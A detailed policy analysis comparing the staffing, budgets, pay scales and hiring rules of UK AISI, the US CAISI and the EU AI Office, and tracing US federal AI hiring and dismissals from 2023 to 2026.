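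Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the amount "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million when the science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He argued that CAISI would have too many responsibilities for the smaller sum, but conceded that nobody could yet know exactly how much it needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire, again because the right number was unclear.

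The $100 million still has support. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for it, and the Republican chairman, Brian Babin, favoured an increase without naming a figure. When Obernolte repeated the number to Kratsios in July, Kratsios agreed that CAISI could "benefit from more resources" but did not endorse an amount. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give more money to CAISI, which tests its models. The same $100 million appears in the draft Great American AI Act, which would have had CAISI license and supervise auditors. A body with that job would need far more people than one that only tests models, so the amount CAISI needs depends heavily on which law passes.

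The Federation of American Scientists gave a more detailed estimate in a memo proposing an enlarged "CAISI+". The body would have 80 to 150 technical staff and would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Between 40 and 60 per cent of the staff would do technical research, and another 25 to 35 per cent would work on security, for instance by attacking models to find their weaknesses. If those two groups made up three-quarters of the staff, CAISI+ would employ between 107 and 200 people in all, fewer than UK AISI had in August 2025.

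The running costs look plausible. They come to between $0.84 million and $1.03 million per technical employee, if the low budget goes with the small team and the high budget with the large one. UK AISI, with 100 technical staff and a budget of $80 million to $90 million, spends $0.8 million to $0.9 million per technical employee. The set-up costs are harder to check against Britain's, because they include a computing facility secure enough to withstand attacks by foreign states. Holding developers' model weights would require such a facility, and building it would take long enough that the memo recommended starting to plan at once.

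### Proposals to enlarge the AI Office

European campaigners have mostly argued by comparison. In early 2025 Voss wanted more than 200 people working on the AI rules in 2026. He said Britain had five times the EU's capacity for overseeing AI, even though it had no AI law to enforce. He was comparing all of UK AISI's staff, more than 150 people, with the 30 or so in the AI Office who worked on the act. UK AISI had less than twice as many staff as the full AI Office, which had 85, but that comparison would have been unfair in the other direction because much of the office did other work, such as promoting AI.

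In September 2026, eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to raise its enforcement staff to 160 by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on the Czech site AI Founders. The article gives a starting figure of 36 and does not explain how the signatories chose 160. In 2025, Transformer had mentioned 160 as a possible size for the entire office, which already had over 140 people by June 2026. Reaching 160 would therefore be a large increase if the target covers only the safety unit, but a very small one if it covers the whole office.

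If it means the unit, going from 36 to 160 in four years would take 31 additional people a year, before replacing anyone who left. That is roughly the same as repeating the July 2026 expansion every year and assigning all the recruits to the unit. AI Founders predicts that a team of 36 will mostly act on complaints, and that checks will become systematic once the team reaches about half the requested size. That is plausible, but the article offers no evidence for that threshold.

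A testing body's workload is a better guide to how many staff it needs than another country's headcount, because the number depends on how thorough its tests must be. Suppose six developers each release four models a year that a government wants to test. If five people can test a model in two weeks, the year's work comes to 240 person-weeks, enough for five or six people who each work 44 weeks. If a thorough test takes ten people six weeks, it comes to 1,440 person-weeks, enough for 33. Building new tests, writing up results and advising ministers would require more staff.

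### What a headcount leaves out

A small team that has trained frontier models can do work that a much larger team of newcomers cannot, so headcount can hide gaps in expertise. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces* compared the expertise the three bodies had recruited. Within three months of its founding, UK AISI had hired people with more than 50 years' combined experience at frontier AI companies. The American institute had hired Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. The AI Office, more than 100 days after its founding, had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser.

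Similar reservations apply to CAISI today. Transformer describes it as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, with Christiano still in charge of AI safety. The AI Office has since found a lead scientific adviser, but at least two of its staff moved to UK AISI in 2025. That is a tiny number, but losing two experienced people can affect a unit of 40.

Testing bodies need access to models as well as skilled staff. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a September 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from UK AISI. UK AISI has the most researchers of the three bodies, but neither it nor CAISI has the legal power to demand access. The AI Office has that power, though it has fewer researchers than UK AISI.

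How much each person can do depends partly on computing power. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, got better at cyberattacks when it had more computing resources, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Equally skilled testers with less computing power would have found the model less capable and might have wrongly reassured their ministers. Testers also need secure hardware. Without a secure cluster of its own, a government cannot safely host a model's weights, however many people it employs to study them. The Federation of American Scientists memo cites an estimate that a cluster of 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough to verify and evaluate frontier models, far fewer than the 16,000 chips that trained Meta's Llama 3.1.

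### What the three bodies have published

Developers' system cards, which describe how they tested a new model, allow a rough comparison. Transformer reported in July that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credit UK AISI with several vulnerabilities but list none from CAISI. This is consistent with UK AISI, the larger and richer body, doing more testing, but the evidence is thin. Developers decide whom to credit, a count of vulnerabilities does not show how serious each one is, and CAISI may pass some findings to other agencies without publishing them.

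UK AISI also publishes research in its own name. A comparison of open-weight and closed models on its website found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute has also published a large study of AI persuasion in *Science*. Its evaluation of Mythos Preview led two ministers to write an open letter telling company boards to make cybersecurity a priority.

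CAISI's public record is shorter, partly because of the June order to stop publishing test results. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI still came out in July, but by August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. Much of CAISI's work is no longer public. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the company to take the model offline. Transformer found little sign that the results influenced that decision, and the small size of CAISI's staff does not explain that.

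The AI Office is the hardest to compare because its main job is enforcement and it gained its full powers only in August. Its most visible work so far is the information requests it sent to providers that month. Voss has complained that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. However, more evaluators might not have helped with the Hugging Face break-in. Uuk, relaying the New York Times report, notes that the office's power to act was unclear because the AI Act generally exempts tests that a developer runs before releasing a model.

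UK AISI's researchers also have a more direct route to ministers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and on 30 November Downing Street published a four-page letter to the prime minister from the AI Security Institute (2026). CAISI has no permanent director, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the arrangement will let politics shape or suppress CAISI's findings, while others expect it to bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps a bigger budget.

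## Pay and hiring rules

UK AISI, CAISI and the AI Office want to hire many of the same people as the companies whose models they test, but the companies pay several times as much. The companies can also hire almost anyone they like, while the three public bodies have to follow government rules on pay, nationality and hiring procedure.

### What a technical recruit earns

UK AISI offers most technical recruits a salary of between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of a base and a "technical allowance". At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97 per cent applies only to the base, so at the top level it comes to about £21,600, roughly half of what it would be on the full salary.

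CAISI offered a research scientist a salary of $120,579 to $195,200 in December 2025, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. Two months later, the range for a job testing frontier models was $121,785 to $197,200, according to a job-board copy of NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026). Transformer found that AI Office salaries ranged from $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, on which staff pay very little tax. The Commission's 2026 call for contract staff doesn't mention a salary.

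The median software engineer at an AI company earns more than $500,000, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration. The figure comes from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their own pay. Such totals usually include company shares, whose value can rise or fall.

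The table compares these offers before and after tax. It converts pounds at $1.34 and applies 2026 rates of national income tax and social security to a single person without children. It leaves out employees' pension contributions and American state taxes.

| Employer | Before tax | After tax |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, technical staff | $87,000–194,000 | $65,000–119,000 |
| CAISI, frontier testing | $122,000–197,000 | $95,000–147,000 |
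| AI Office, 2025 adverts | $55,000–120,000 | Somewhat less than before tax |
| AI company, median software engineer | $500,000 | $340,000 |

A CAISI tester on the top salary would pay about $36,000 in income tax and $14,000 in social security, and the company engineer would pay $138,000 and $21,000. The engineer earns 2.5 times as much before tax and 2.3 times as much after it, so progressive taxation hardly narrows the gap. This comparison understates the gap because it sets CAISI's best-paid tester against an average engineer. Technical staff at the top companies can easily earn seven figures, according to Transformer.

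Tax matters more when comparing Britain with the EU. UK AISI's top salary is more than 60 per cent above the AI Office's before tax, but the two are almost level after tax.

Pay is a problem for only some posts. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the AI Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but couldn't compete for AI experts.

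Some researchers have taken government jobs anyway. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for UK AISI, and Jade Leung had worked at OpenAI before joining. Simon Möller went from Google to the AI Office. Friederike Grosse-Holz left UK AISI for the AI Office, so researchers don't always choose UK AISI over the AI Office. Those who left companies probably took large pay cuts, though Transformer does not give their salaries.

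The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page quotes Irving, its former chief scientist, who found it "extremely motivating to do technical work in this interdisciplinary context", and Yarin Gal, its former research director, who stressed the chance to have real impact. Neither mentions money, and Gal, a professor, may not have given up a company salary. A recruitment page is also unlikely to quote people who turned the job down. Still, UK AISI can offer some things that a company can't, such as access to several developers' models before release and research free from the pressure to sell a product, and some people seem to value these highly.

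### Pay caps and ways round them

The maximum salary on the General Schedule, the pay scale for most US federal staff, was $195,200 in 2025. NIST has its own performance-based pay system, but the top of CAISI's range that December was the same. As Salvador and colleagues explain, agencies can add bonuses of 25 per cent of salary, or 50 per cent with the approval of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel office. Total pay normally cannot exceed $250,600. A 25 per cent bonus would take someone on $195,200 to $244,000, so the larger bonus would add only $6,600 more. OPM can lift the ceiling for posts it considers critical.

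Under current law, the US government could pay a senior tester about half of what the median company engineer earns. But it would have to fund this, and a $50,000 bonus for each of 20 people would use a tenth of CAISI's $10 million.

UK AISI uses a technical allowance to pay more than the usual British limits. It places its research posts outside the civil service's standard pay framework for digital and data jobs because the posts require deep expertise in frontier AI. It can pay even more for the very top job. In June 2026, its *Chief Research Officer* advert offered £230,000 to £240,000, nearly 60 per cent more than the highest level of the ordinary scale.

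This exemption has not solved the problem. In early 2024 the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, offered £105,000 to £135,000 for its fifth and sixth levels. The range was the same in 2026, although inflation had reduced its value and AI companies were competing harder for staff. The institute has also advertised a full-time job working on pay and retention, with a salary of £44,620. The *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* advert describes these issues as top priorities for the institute's director and chief technology officer.

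The European Commission's rigid pay scales leave it little flexibility to attract people from companies, András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer. The Commission's *Make a difference* (2025), an advert for a legal team leader at the AI Office, shows how the scales work for temporary staff. Candidates needed at least five years' legal experience, most of it in leadership or coordination. The successful candidate would start at AD5, the lowest administrator grade, unless a recent competition in the field had set another grade. The Commission could raise this to AD6 or AD7 for reasons including the state of the labour market, but to AD8 only "under very exceptional circumstances". The same limit would apply to a researcher with ten years at a frontier company.

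### Slow recruitment and short contracts

Hiring at the AI Office takes several months. Uuk, head of EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with AI risks, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited.

Applicants to the 2026 call had to register in the EU's general recruitment database and also fill in a separate form by 8 September. The European Commission searches the forms whenever a post becomes vacant and may invite the best matches to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both. It expects the posts to become vacant during 2027, so a successful applicant could wait from about four months to more than a year, during which a company could make them an offer.

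This process leads to a one-year contract that can be extended to six years. The temporary posts start at one to three years and can be extended once, by up to two years, but existing EU officials and people who have passed the EU's competitions get priority for them. Short contracts are less of a problem for a researcher who wants to work in government briefly than for one who would have to move a family to Brussels. They also mean the office has to keep replacing people who have learned how to investigate a model provider.

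CAISI has a quicker procedure because it recruits under direct-hire authority. This is one of several hiring authorities, legal powers that let a US agency recruit outside the ordinary competitive process or pay scale. In an ordinary competition, an agency must rank applicants and give preference to military veterans. Under direct hire, the hiring official at NIST sees every applicant who meets the minimum requirements and can pick any of them.

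NIST's advert gives a "severe shortage of candidates" as its reason for using direct hire. The phrase is mostly a legal formula, so it is weak evidence of a shortage. An agency can use direct hire only where there is a severe shortage or a critical need, and OPM has approved it for technical AI jobs across the government until 2028. The phrase would therefore appear even if this post had attracted hundreds of good applicants.

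Some of the ordinary hiring rules remain. CAISI classes its frontier testers as IT specialists, so applicants have to show experience of "customer service". They can qualify only through experience, so a doctorate in machine learning isn't enough by itself. A recruit may also have to serve a one-year trial, after which the job ends automatically unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person is in the public interest. That might well make someone hesitate to leave a secure job at a company.

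Faster hiring helps only when posts are open. On 30 September 2026, none of CAISI's six teams was recruiting, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, and Congress had not yet decided whether to fund the 34 extra posts NIST wanted. CAISI can bring in some people without hiring them, for instance as guest researchers (NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*), and some fellowships serve the same purpose.

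### Citizenship and security clearance

UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Its non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, which admit Commonwealth citizens and people with settled status, among others. CAISI employs only US citizens, so it can't recruit a Canadian or Indian researcher who already works at an American AI company.

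The AI Office requires EU citizenship and satisfactory knowledge of a second EU language. Siddhi Pal, who studies AI talent at the European think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of AI experts with European nationality is very small. Many of them move to the United States for higher pay or settle in European centres of AI research such as London and Paris. The AI Office, which is in Brussels, has to recruit from those who are left or persuade others to come back.

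The Commission also tries to balance its staff among the 27 member states. Baneth thought this was more likely an unspoken political wish than a fixed rule. Consistent with his view, the 2025 advert encouraged applications from 15 under-represented countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Poland, but reserved no posts for them and said selection would be based on merit. According to Transformer, the pressure for balance has still slowed hiring. Its effect is probably much smaller than that of the citizenship rule, which excludes most of the world's researchers.

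Security clearance requirements prevent UK AISI from applying its open hiring policy to its most sensitive work. Vetting officials need a record to check, so the two lower levels of British national security vetting usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK. The highest level, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten. One UK AISI advert for chemical and biological research, copied on IT Jobs Watch as *Research Scientist*, stated that vetting largely restricted the post to UK nationals and that this overrode the general rule.

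### Do the exemptions explain UK AISI's growth?

By August 2025 UK AISI had about 90 technical staff. The AI Office had hired 27 technology specialists in its two recruitment rounds of 2024, plus a few others. Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, credited the institute's freedom from ordinary bureaucracy, telling Transformer that this let it operate like "great startups within government". The 2024 advert, for example, marked the post "not fair and open", an official label for an appointment outside the civil service's normal open competition, and offered 12 to 24 months' work.

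The pay exemption probably explains less of the difference in technical staff than it seems to. At the top of the two pay scales, the low taxes AI Office staff pay make up for almost all of the gap. At the bottom, UK AISI's recruits take home at least $10,000 more. UK AISI can also hire experienced people at a senior level, which the Commission's grading rules make difficult. These advantages are real, but hardly enough to account for a technical staff about three times as large.

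UK AISI's freedom to hire foreigners may matter more. It can recruit EU citizens, Americans and everyone else, while the AI Office can't recruit the British. London also already has many AI researchers, who can change jobs without moving.

However, UK AISI had more than twice the AI Office's starting budget, and CAISI's record suggests that budget is important. CAISI offers its testers at least as much pay as UK AISI does and can bypass the usual ranking of candidates, yet it is the smallest of the three bodies. Its citizenship rule may have held it back, but its $10 million budget would have kept it small anyway.

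Money can't be the whole explanation either. Applications for the AI Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty about nine months later. The Commission evidently wanted to fill it, so the delay must have come from the procedure, the terms or a lack of suitable European candidates.

UK AISI also benefited from having no law to enforce. It could spend most of its technical budget on researchers and let them publish and choose their own projects. The AI Office also needed lawyers and case handlers, and its technical staff have to build cases that will survive a challenge in court, work that many researchers would find less attractive. Uuk, however, told Transformer that the EU's smaller ambitions are harder to understand because it has a law to apply.

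A comparison of only three bodies can't show how much each advantage contributed. Most likely, funding determined how many posts UK AISI had, and the exemptions determined how quickly it filled them and with whom. Figures on each body's unfilled funded posts and rejected job offers would test this.

### AI skills in federal job listings

The three testing bodies account for a tiny part of government hiring. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) covered the whole US civil service but focused mainly on agencies that want to use AI rather than govern it. It drew on agencies' lists of their AI projects, 11 interviews with current and former employees of eight agencies, and job listings from January 2016 to March 2026.

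Of about 56,000 technical listings, a little more than 1,600, or just under 3 per cent, mentioned AI skills. The study did not measure the share of federal technology staff who understand AI. That share could differ because one listing can lead to several hires or none, and people already in government may have learned about AI since they joined. Brookings also found recent listings for jobs meant to speed up the use of AI that did not mention AI, so a search for the term would miss them.

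AI job listings rose from none in 2016 to 318 in 2024, about 8 per cent of that year's technical listings, and then fell along with overall federal hiring. About a third of the AI listings used a faster hiring route, compared with 17 per cent of other technical listings, so agencies were already using their special hiring powers fairly often for these jobs.

Of the job listings where Brookings could identify the pay scale, 60 per cent were at a grade that starts at around $100,000 or higher, which is good pay by federal standards. Interviewees described the lack of promotion as a bigger problem than pay, the usual complaint. Technical staff who reach the top of their track have to move sideways to another agency or leave. Eleven interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they suggest that a higher starting salary would do little to keep people who can't be promoted.

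### US Tech Force

In December 2025 OPM launched the US Tech Force, which recruits mostly early-career technologists for two-year stints in federal agencies. Salaries range from about $130,000 to $195,000, and OPM wanted 1,000 recruits by the end of March 2026, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025).

Salvador and colleagues report more than 35,000 expressions of interest in the first month, or 35 for every place. Expressing interest takes little effort, and many of these people were surely unsuitable, but if one in 20 had been suitable, OPM could have filled the programme almost twice over.

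Getting them into their jobs took much longer. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reported that the programme had made 180 to 200 hires by May, but only ten had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by 17 November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). If agencies keep adding roughly 90 people a month, as they did from June to November, they will reach 1,000 around May 2027, more than a year late.

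Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, blamed the lengthy procedures that recruits go through after being selected. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's programme for approving cloud services, blamed veterans' preference, a rule that CAISI avoids through direct hire. The government's procedures therefore seem to have limited the hiring of early-career technologists more than its salaries did.

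Tech Force is still large by American standards. The Biden administration's AI hiring drive brought in around 250 people in its first year, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. But Tech Force is meant to modernise the government's technology, so most of the 500 probably won't test frontier models or write AI rules. Many will also leave after two years. In November, Newhouse (2026) reported in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* that a House bill would give federal technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs.

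Salvador and colleagues want Congress to give Tech Force $50 million so that OPM could pay a third of each fellow's salary. That is $50,000 for each of 1,000 fellows, or a third of a $150,000 salary. Agencies now pay the whole salary, so the subsidy would give them a reason to take more fellows, but it would not speed up onboarding.

Their other two proposals are better suited to experienced researchers. A "Tech Force Reserve" would let people work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their company jobs, starting with a $100 million pilot at the Pentagon. A new hiring authority for "Highly Qualified AI Experts" would let agency heads or their chief AI officers each hire up to 20 people outside the normal procedures and pay ranges, as the Pentagon already can for other experts. Twenty such people could transform a body the size of CAISI if it had the budget to pay them.

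### Shares and conflicts of interest

People from AI companies often hold much of their wealth in shares, which creates another obstacle that higher salaries would not remove. US rules bar officials from working on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their finances. An official can sometimes keep the shares and avoid the matter, but a tester who avoided every leading developer would have little work left. Salvador and colleagues write that, in practice, experts from industry have to sell most of their stakes in private technology companies.

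The cost can exceed the lost salary. If a researcher sells $1 million of shares to join CAISI and the share price doubles over the next two years, the researcher has given up a gain of $1 million, more than five times CAISI's top salary. Employees also usually forfeit shares they have not yet earned when they leave a company.

There is good reason for the rule, since a tester who owned shares in a developer would profit from a favourable report on its model and might profit from a damaging report on a rival's. Selling the shares removes that motive, but a tester who hopes to return to a company in two years still has a reason not to offend it, and may take knowledge of the government's tests back to it.

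Tech Force is designed to move people between companies and government. According to OPM, its partner companies, including the AI firms Scale AI and Cognition AI, can nominate employees for temporary government service and help create routes into private jobs afterwards. Brookings urged the government to address real or perceived conflicts of interest in such programmes, particularly where people move directly from a company into government and back, but it did not describe a case of bias.

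The proposed reserve would make the problem worse, because its members would still draw a company salary while working for the government. That may be acceptable for someone who repairs an agency's payment system, but it would be much harder to defend for someone who tests their employer's model or helps decide which models the government should test.

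## How the US government gained and lost technical staff, 2023 to 2026

Between October 2023 and October 2024, the US government hired more than 250 people to work on AI, after loosening some of the rules that normally slow federal recruitment. By April 2025, only about a tenth were still there, according to an estimate by an official who had helped recruit them. The government had found qualified people willing to take the jobs, so a shortage of such people cannot explain why it soon had so few.

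### The AI Talent Surge

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 launched a "National AI Talent Surge", and OPM gave agencies two hiring authorities to carry it out. Agencies could use direct hire for AI jobs in six occupations, including computer scientist, data scientist and program analyst. They could also make temporary appointments of up to four years and adjust the required qualifications. About 30 per cent of AI job adverts used direct hire in the first few months, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024).

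Much of the recruitment was through three existing programmes. The US Digital Service hired senior technologists to improve public services, the Presidential Innovation Fellows programme placed senior people in agencies for a year, and the US Digital Corps offered two-year fellowships to people early in their careers. The table gives the task force's figures for each route.

| Route | Rise in AI applicants | AI hires to 31 March 2024 | Planned, April to August 2024 |
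|---|---|---|---|
| US Digital Service | 2,325% | 1 | 7 |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 604% | 21 | 13 |
| US Digital Corps | 176% | 0 | 52 |
| Agencies' own hiring | About 200% | More than 150 | Not given |

Applicants far outnumbered places. The Digital Service attracted 507 new applicants with AI-related expertise and had room for eight. The two fellowship programmes received more than 2,500 applications for AI-related roles within two weeks of the order and planned to take 86 fellows for those roles in 2024, or about one for every 29 applications. Some people will have applied more than once and many won't have been suitable, but the government still had candidates to choose from, even though the task force admitted it could not match private pay for technical jobs.

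The task force counted at least 172 hires by the end of March 2024. The total passed 200 in July, according to Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far*, and 250 by the order's first anniversary, according to the Biden-Harris Administration's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). These figures imply that hiring slowed from about 34 people a month to about 11, though part of the apparent slowdown may come from a difference in who was counted. The task force counted "AI and AI-enabling" staff, including lawyers, product managers and technical recruiters, while the later total counted "AI practitioners".

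The target is also unclear. Federal News Network reported a goal of 500 hires by the end of September 2025, but Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* added up the task force's actual and planned hires to get a projection of 750. The surge had therefore reached either half or a third of its target, with 11 months left. Even 750 hires would not have met the need that agencies reported to the task force, which exceeded their planned hiring by over 350 people.

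None of these totals includes the Pentagon, which planned to hire more than 9,000 people for AI-related work by fiscal 2025. It would have been hard to check whether it did, because the Pentagon had yet to define and identify its AI workforce. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in a review of that workforce that the Pentagon set a timeline for doing so.

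### How many recruits worked on policy

The surge had three purposes: using AI in government, building the capacity to make and enforce AI policy, and supporting research. Neither the task force nor the White House, in its anniversary figures, broke down the hires by purpose, so the number who worked on policy or regulation is unknown.

Most published examples of the recruits' work involve using AI. The largest identifiable group was the Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps, which had over 30 members by October 2024 and was meant to apply AI to problems such as airport delays, border security and child sexual exploitation. Other recruits worked on Social Security waiting times and veterans' medical care. Some wrote policy, but the task force's example is policy on the government's own use of AI, which binds agencies rather than the companies that develop frontier models. The surge is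 therefore good evidence about the government's ability to attract technologists in general, but much weaker evidence about whether it can attract people who can regulate AI developers.

In September 2024, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined 13 of the order's requirements on AI management and staffing and found that all of them had been fully implemented. But these requirements were to convene a task force, issue guidance on pay, draw up recruitment plans and "consider" temporary appointments, so an agency could meet them without retaining anyone it recruited.

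Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, praised OPM for authorising direct hire but warned that the surge could become a "talent blip", according to Stanford Law School's summary of his remarks. He was concerned that OPM had not produced a forecast of the AI staff the government would need or a separate job classification for them, both of which were overdue under a 2020 law. The surge was brief, but mostly for a different reason.

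### The dismissals of 2025

Former officials told Bennett of *TIME* that the new Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), led by Elon Musk, dismissed hundreds of recently hired technologists in the months after President Trump revoked the order (*Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, April 2025). DOGE also took over the US Digital Service and dismissed some of its staff. Musk closed 18F, a technology team at the General Services Administration that had helped build the tax agency's free online filing service.

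The estimate that a tenth of the AI recruits remained came from Angelica Quirarte, who had helped hire about 250 of them and resigned 23 days into the new administration. It implies that about 225 had left within months. Quirarte knew the group well, but her estimate was not a count from personnel records. It also doesn't separate people whom the government dismissed from those who resigned or whose appointments ended. The Presidential Innovation Fellows, for example, normally served for a year, so many of the 21 who had joined by March 2024 would have been due to leave by the following spring under any president. However, other former officials told Bennett that the administration had quickly pushed out most of the recruits.

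The White House and its budget office did not respond to Bennett's questions. The dismissals seem to have followed from DOGE's general aim of cutting spending it considered wasteful and shrinking the federal workforce, rather than from a judgement that the government had too many AI experts. On 3 April 2025 the budget director, Russell Vought, told agencies to recruit people with experience of "designing, deploying, and scaling AI systems". Former officials complained that the government had just dismissed people with that experience. Brookings noted that the administration also kept much of the structure that Biden had set up or expanded, including chief AI officers and public lists of each agency's AI projects.

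The cuts were still affecting agencies' use of AI in late 2026. An IT official at the Agriculture Department said they had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). But federal technical capacity was already weak before 2025. Salvador and colleagues, whose think tank supports the administration, argue that the government had been "dangerously behind on AI" for years and had lacked the staff to anticipate even foreseeable trends.

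### Why new teams lost the most

To dismiss an established employee, a US agency must usually give reasons and follow a set procedure, and the employee can appeal. New recruits have few of these protections during their probation, which typically lasts a year. An administration that wants to cut staff quickly will therefore start with them, whatever their skills.

Cuts to probationary staff affect new teams far more than old ones. An office of 100 people that replaces a tenth of its staff each year has about ten on probation at any time. In an office of the same size that opened less than a year ago and recruited from outside government, all 100 are on probation. Governments tend to set up new offices for new technologies, so these cuts can remove a large share of the AI experts even when they take no account of what people do.

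Probationary dismissals alone probably don't explain a loss of 90 per cent. The main wave came in mid-February 2025, so a one-year probation would have covered people who joined after mid-February 2024. On the official figures, about 78 of the 250 recruits joined after March 2024. If hiring was even over the five months to the end of March, about 50 more joined between mid-February and the end of that month. About 130 people, roughly half the group, would therefore have been on probation. If Quirarte's estimate is right, nearly 100 others must have left in some other way.

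Many of them may have held temporary appointments. DOGE's dismissals covered people on probation and "term" employees, whom agencies hire for a fixed period. These fixed-period appointments had helped agencies hire quickly but gave recruits weak job protection. The US Digital Corps partly addressed this because its two-year fellowships led to permanent jobs, but fellows who started in the summer of 2024 would not have reached that point until 2026.

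Some former officials expected the dismissals to put off future applicants. Deirdre Mulligan, who had run the White House's national AI office under Biden, told Bennett that many people would "think twice" about government work, and Quirarte thought it would be "really hard" to hire more technologists. The strong response to US Tech Force suggests otherwise, at least for people early in their careers. By November 2026 it had about twice as many recruits as the surge. Experienced researchers may have reacted differently because they have more to lose by leaving a secure job.

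### CAISI's directors

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. Governments say people with his kind of experience are the hardest to recruit. Within days the department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

Accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job. The Associated Press wrote in its November story for ABC News that the administration hired and then fired a director within days. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still completing onboarding when the department picked Fall. Either way, the government had found a frontier AI researcher willing to take the job and then decided against him.

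A Commerce official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said only that the department had decided to "move in a different direction". A spokesman praised Fall's scientific leadership. Mitchell pointed out that Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration, having refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and that the defence secretary had declared the company a "supply chain risk". The timing makes a connection plausible, but Commerce did not confirm one. The department may also simply have objected to putting someone in charge of testing a recent employer's models, though it didn't mention that either.

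Fall resigned in July, after three months. Arvind Raman, director of NIST since 30 June, also became acting director of CAISI. According to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, a Commerce official said that the department had always intended Fall's appointment to be temporary and that Raman was already reviewing candidates. In the April statement that Mitchell quoted, the department had called Fall the "next Director" without mentioning a time limit.

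The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but more than three months later, on 8 November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI still didn't have one. Suitable people may have turned the job down, or the administration may not have decided what it wanted. The second explanation has some support because the White House was changing who would oversee CAISI at the same time.

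On 12 October, The Information, a technology news site, reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official cited coordination problems with Commerce and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had himself invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage CAISI, which was around the time the department replaced Burns.

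The government would not lose any staff through the move, and CAISI's work might become more useful if the White House has been making decisions without it. But Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Researchers who care about publishing unwelcome results may be reluctant to join a testing body that answers to the president's advisers. The Associated Press also reported that CAISI had lost staff, but did not say how many or why.

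### The Pentagon's responsible-AI office

Counts of filled and unfilled posts in offices that oversee AI are rare, but one exists for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's adoption of AI. A division of the CDAO handles "Responsible AI", the department's approach to making its systems safe and trustworthy. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an AI ethicist. As of February 2026 it had filled three, according to GAO's review of October 2026, reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

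In explaining the vacancies to GAO, the CDAO cited reorganisation rather than a lack of candidates. The Pentagon moved the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in August 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Until then it had reported to the deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking official. The CDAO was "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" while it restructured, according to the review, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The restructuring explains why the posts stayed empty in 2026, but not why the office hadn't filled them in the more than two years it had before the count.

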